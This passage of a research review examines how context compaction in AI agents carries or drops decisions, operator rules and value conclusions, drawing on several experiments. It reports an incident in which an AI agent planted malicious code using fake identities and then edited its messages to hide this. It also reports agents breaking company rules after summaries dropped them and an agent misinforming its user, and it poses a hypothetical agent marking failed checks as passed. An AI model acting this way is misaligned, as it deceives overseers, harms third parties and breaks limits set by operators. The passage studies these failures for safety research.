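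The agent investigated for 333 transcript entries. It worked out in its reasoning that an add-on could intercept Pi's own copy function and clean the text as it was copied, and decided to build one. The context filled up before it had written any code. After compaction, the agent came to believe that an add-on couldn't intercept the copy function. It built a workaround and wrongly told the user that nothing better was possible.

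Woolford and Suzuki saved the session as it stood just before the compaction and restarted it many times, varying how the software compacted the history. They counted the decision as kept if the run's finished code intercepted Pi's copy function. Three AI scorers judged the code without knowing which method each run had used, and they agreed every time.

| What the agent had after the restart | Runs that kept the decision |
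|---|---|
| The full history, with no compaction | 15 of 15 |
| Its own visible words, guidance on what was missing, and a tool for searching the full history | 24 of 35 |
| The same, without the guidance | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with guidance but no access to its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| Pi's default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A digest that another add-on produced by fixed rules | 12 of 35 |

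All 15 agents without compaction kept to the original plan, which shows that the decision was stable. Six of them raised the same doubts that later led most of the compacted agents to abandon it, but they resolved those doubts in the plan's favour, usually within an entry or two.

The method that kept the agent's own words also gave it guidance and a search tool, so the 24 successes can't all be due to those words. Removing the guidance lowered the success rate by an amount that could easily be chance. Without access to the earlier reasoning, agents still kept the decision in 57 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for the default summary and the digest combined, so the preserved words probably account for much of the advantage.

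The gap was even wider when a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, took over the same history from Qwen. It kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs when given the original agent's visible words, again without the reasoning, and in none of 20 when given the default summary.

One limitation is that Woolford designed the winning method, though the pair registered their hypotheses and tests in advance. A more serious one is that all the evidence comes from one decision in one session. They have found only a few similar cases, none as clear.

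### How a decision gets through compaction

Woolford and Suzuki suggest that a decision is carried both by its explicit statement, which in this case appeared only in the agent's reasoning, and by what the agent visibly said and did because it had decided. Just after working out the plan, for instance, the agent wrote that it would check how an add-on's interface "is wired to" the object that controls Pi's screen. That remark makes sense only if the agent is considering a route through that object.

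None of the compaction methods left the explicit statement in the new context. With the full version of the researchers' method, six agents found the plan from the earlier reasoning when they searched. Five adopted it at once and kept the decision. The sixth had already settled on another approach by the time it searched, and did not switch back.

The visible consequences mattered more often. Among the 70 runs without access to reasoning, 28 repeated or paraphrased the remark about the wiring, and 75 per cent of those kept the decision, compared with 45 per cent of the others. Across all compacted Qwen runs, agents that had the plan in mind when they reread Pi's copying code kept the decision 86 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for agents that reread it without the plan. These comparisons are exploratory, since a generally more careful agent might have been more likely both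 to notice the remark and to keep the decision.

A change in priorities could survive summarisation in the same way. Suppose the hospital agent decides in its reasoning that finishing matters more than honesty, then marks several failed checks as passed. The summary might not mention honesty but still list the altered checks as completed work. The agent could then keep marking failed checks as passed, and a person searching the summary for a statement about values would find none.

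Compaction can also introduce a conclusion that the agent never reached. Of Qwen's 35 default summaries, 26 stated flatly that an add-on couldn't intercept the copy function, although the agent had established that it could. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had only read in the summary. Qwen often recovered, and the wording of its summaries had no clear link to the outcome. All of Terra's summaries presented the work as a finished investigation, and Terra never recovered. So if an agent's priorities look different after compaction, researchers should check whether the summary caused the change before looking for a long process of reflection.

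Most of the agents that lost the decision returned to a doubt they had already resolved. They could rebuild the doubt from the code, but they no longer had the resolution. This is mildly reassuring about conclusions that conflict with training. If an agent argues itself out of its objection to lying and a summary drops the argument, the weights can produce the objection again, and the agent would have to find the argument again. But Woolford and Suzuki tested a software design choice, so their experiment doesn't show how reliably this would happen with a moral objection.

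### Rules in the context and norms in the weights

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared instructions that exist only in the context with norms that models already hold from training. Each test began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Many turns of ordinary work followed, then a request that the agent would naturally fulfil by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's action, for example by reading the recipient's address.

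Across nine tasks and seven models, agents never broke a rule that was still in their context. After one compaction, they broke it 30 per cent of the time. Without the rule, they took the action it prohibited 47 per cent of the time, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59 per cent of cases.

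The violations happened because summaries left the rule out. Agents broke the rule 38 per cent of the time when a summary dropped it, and never when a summary kept it. Chen confirmed the cause by editing GLM-5.1's summary. The agent broke the rule in 60 per cent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back. GLM also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens, so a context of that length didn't cause the violations by itself.

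Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. DeepSeek broke the rules in 93 per cent of runs with its own summaries but only 13 per cent with GLM's. GLM broke them in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries and 53 per cent with DeepSeek's. The test covered only the five company rules, with 15 runs for each pairing. One model can therefore look much more reliable than another just because it writes better summaries.

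Whether training already discouraged the action made a large difference.

| Prohibited action | Discouraged by training? | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an email in a language other than English | no | 67 |
| Emailing someone outside the company | no | 62 |
| Sending a status report by email | no | 43 |
| Spending more than $100 | no | 43 |
| Running a database command outside the approved region | no | 33 |
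| Deleting data from a live database | yes | 14 |
| Reading a secret access key | yes | 10 |
| Disclosing a customer's social security number | yes | 0 |
| Switching off security logs | yes | 0 |

The average rise was 50 points for the company rules and 6 for the norms that training supports. An agent that has lost the rule about social security numbers can still refuse to disclose one, because the disposition to refuse is also in its weights. The smaller rise therefore doesn't show that summaries preserved the supported norms better.

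A conclusion that an agent reaches in its context has no such backup. If the summary drops the conclusion and its consequences, the agent goes back to what its training favours. Compaction can therefore do harm, by making an agent forget limits a company has set, or help, by making it forget its own argument that lying is acceptable.

Chen's agents had unusually short summaries. In a separate test, 88 per cent of summaries kept the rule when the length limit was 300 words, but 23 per cent did when it was 15, and violations rose from 7 to 28 per cent. Longer summaries would probably lose fewer rules and fewer of the agent's own conclusions.

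### Why a value might not behave like a rule

A summary written to help an agent continue its task can easily leave out a rule about outside emails, because the rule is irrelevant to most of the work between when it is given and when it is tested. An agent's conclusion about its priorities, such as "finishing matters more than honesty", affects the next step, and Pi's default summary has a heading for key decisions. Such a conclusion might therefore survive more often than the company rules did.

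A prohibition also leaves few traces when an agent obeys it. If an agent obeys a rule against sending outside emails, its transcript looks much like that of an agent that never needed to send one. But an agent that acts on a new priority produces altered records, excuses and plans, and any of these could lead it back to that priority after the original statement of it is gone.

There is also reason to expect conclusions about values to influence an agent less than company rules do after a context is summarised. Chen's agents always obeyed a company rule if the summary kept it, presumably because the rule didn't conflict with their training. An agent may not act on a conclusion that does conflict with its training, even if the summary keeps it.

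Whether text survives also depends on where it is stored. Chen found no rise in violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the software carried forward unchanged, but a 50-point rise when the same rule was a standing instruction from the user. Agents don't normally write their own system prompts, but if a developer let them, the conclusions they wrote there would have the same protection as the operator's rules.

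### Summaries that distort a goal

Summaries can fail in ways other than dropping a goal. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied failures in summaries of 200 research, coding and office tasks. They chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, interrupted a successful run of each partway through, and had each of 12 models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent then tried to finish the task from the summary.

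The agent succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time on average, and 68.5 per cent with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Some of the failures may be due to a limit on actions that is stricter than in real use. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed, so it had few to spare for looking anything up again.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare the summaries used in failed attempts with the original histories, and checked a sample of its judgements themselves. About a quarter of the failures followed a summary that had changed or lost a goal, a restriction or a standard for success, even though the agent still had the original task instructions word for word. Agents in these cases were 10.5 percentage points more likely to act on an unproven assumption. Because the analysis covers only failures, it doesn't show how often distorted goals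 did no harm.

Summaries presented open questions as settled more often than they distorted goals. They stated an unresolved hypothesis as a conclusion in 46 per cent of the failures where the agent ran out of steps and 57 per cent of the other failures. Summaries reopened or dropped a question the agent had explicitly resolved in less than 4 per cent of failures, so the session that Woolford and Suzuki studied looks unusual. One likely reason is that the agent in that session resolved the question only in its reasoning, which Pi doesn't show to the model that writes the summary.

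For values, the common error is the more worrying one. An agent might write that finishing the task could matter more than honesty in this case, and add two reasons for doubt. If the summary includes only the claim that finishing takes priority, the agent continues with a firmer conclusion than it had reached and none of the reasons against it. Li and colleagues' coin experiments suggest that such a bare statement could influence the agent a lot or very little, depending on its wording.

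Files can also preserve the effects of a decision without any summary. Chen and colleagues restarted some coding tasks with no history or summary, but with the files as the agent had left them. When they restarted three quarters of the way through a task, the agent finished 72 per cent of the time from those files and 16 per cent from the original ones. In research tasks, where progress existed only in the context, it finished 7 per cent of the time without a summary. If the hospital agent has written a script that marks failed checks as passed, the script will keep doing so after compaction, even if the agent's preference for finishing has disappeared.

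### An attack that outlasted its context

The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident is the closest real example of harmful conduct that continued through compaction. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge, with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to vouch for the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

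Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a 34.5-hour timeline of this run. The attack seems to have continued through several compactions. The institute's blog post doesn't mention the compactions, but its full technical report reportedly says compaction was an important influence on the agent's behaviour, because summaries can pass on false assumptions.

Other things besides the summaries could have kept the attack going. The proposed code change was still open on the website, and the accounts and messages that supported it were still there. An agent that looked at them after a compaction could have worked out the plan, much as Qwen did from its remark about the wiring. The assigned task also stayed the same. In some runs, a configuration error made the agent believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope, and it would have had the same reason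 to believe this after each compaction.

The weights also affect what an agent does after compaction. The institute's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, so a fresh copy had a substantial chance of starting something similar. If an agent already engaged in an attack continues after nearly every compaction, its rate is far above 21 per cent, and something from the earlier run must explain the difference. That could be the open accounts and the unfinished plan rather than a changed value.

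The agent's beliefs may also explain a good deal. The project was hosted on GitHub, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the developers it was deceiving were part of the test. AISI describes the evidence about the agent's beliefs as mixed. A mistaken belief may not be the whole explanation. In the separate case that Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after edits to the transcript led it to acknowledge a greater chance of real harm.

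Woolford and Suzuki's method could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could restart the run at one of its compactions inside a simulated copy of the website. In some reruns they would delete the assumption about the developers from the summary, and in others remove the accounts and the open code change. If the attack stopped only when they edited the summary, then the summary had kept the attack going.

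### What a fresh run restores

A fresh run restores the trained behaviour because any conclusion that existed only in the old context is gone, however firmly the agent held it. Compaction is a much less complete reset, since it removes the transcript but is meant to keep the task going in the same direction.

What an agent leaves in its surroundings survives the reset. One agent in the UK incident left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these. They had no memory of the first agent's reasoning, but they could continue from its work. Notes that an agent deliberately saves for later runs can also pass on its conclusions. In the small follow-up to the overwork experiment, such notes shifted the attitudes of new agents.

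To restore trained behaviour, an operator would have to start a new session and clean up the files, notes and accounts that the old run left behind. If the changed behaviour returns after a thorough cleaning, the cause is probably in the weights or the task, and it would be a mistake to call it a change of values in context.

### Measuring survival over repeated compactions

None of the controlled experiments in this section measured how a conclusion about values fares over many compactions. A good test would need to know how often a fresh session makes the same choice, because an agent can arrive at a conclusion again without having kept it. If *P*₀ is the share of fresh sessions that choose the new option, *P*ᶠ is the share with the full context, and *P*ₖ is the share after *k* compactions, then the surviving part of the effect is

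*S*ₖ = (*P*ₖ − *P*₀) / (*P*ᶠ − *P*₀)

A value of 1 means that compaction removed nothing, and a value of 0 means that the agent is back to its fresh-session behaviour.

The estimate of how much of the effect survives a summary can change considerably with how often agents started from scratch would make the same choice. Woolford and Suzuki did not run any such agents in their main experiments. If none of them would have chosen to intercept the copy function, the default summary preserved 37 per cent of the original effect, and the method that kept the agent's words preserved 69 per cent. If 30 per cent would have chosen it, the figures are about 10 and 55 per cent.

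Tests need repeated compactions because the result after one is a poor guide to the result after ten. Suppose the first compaction halves the effect. If each later one halves it again, about 0.1 per cent of the original effect is left after ten. But if the first compaction also turns the conclusion into a short, firm instruction, and each later summary keeps 98 per cent of the remaining effect, about 42 per cent is left after ten.

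After each compaction, researchers could question a copy of the run, as Ding and colleagues did, about a value conflict that the summary's wording doesn't cover.

| Change to the experiment | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Delete the conclusion from the summary | Whether its other traces are enough to carry it |
| Add the conclusion to a summary of an unrelated session | Whether the statement is enough by itself |
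| Have a different model write the summary | Whether survival depends on who takes the notes |
| Restore the original files after each compaction | Whether the agent's work is carrying the conclusion |
| Use a conclusion that training supports, or one it is neutral about | Whether training wears down opposing conclusions faster |

The last comparison is the most direct test of whether context can rival trained values. Researchers would also need to record separately whether each summary contains the conclusion and whether the agent acts on it. If summaries keep "finish first" as often as they keep a neutral preference, but agents act on "finish first" less and less, training is correcting the agent each time it reads the summary. If agents act on both equally often, training is providing little resistance.

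Such a test would require many long runs. Woolford and Suzuki needed 35 runs per method for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a rate of 40 per cent from one of 70 per cent. Detecting a rise in hidden failures from 1 to 5 per cent would take several hundred runs per condition, each long enough to fill the context many times.
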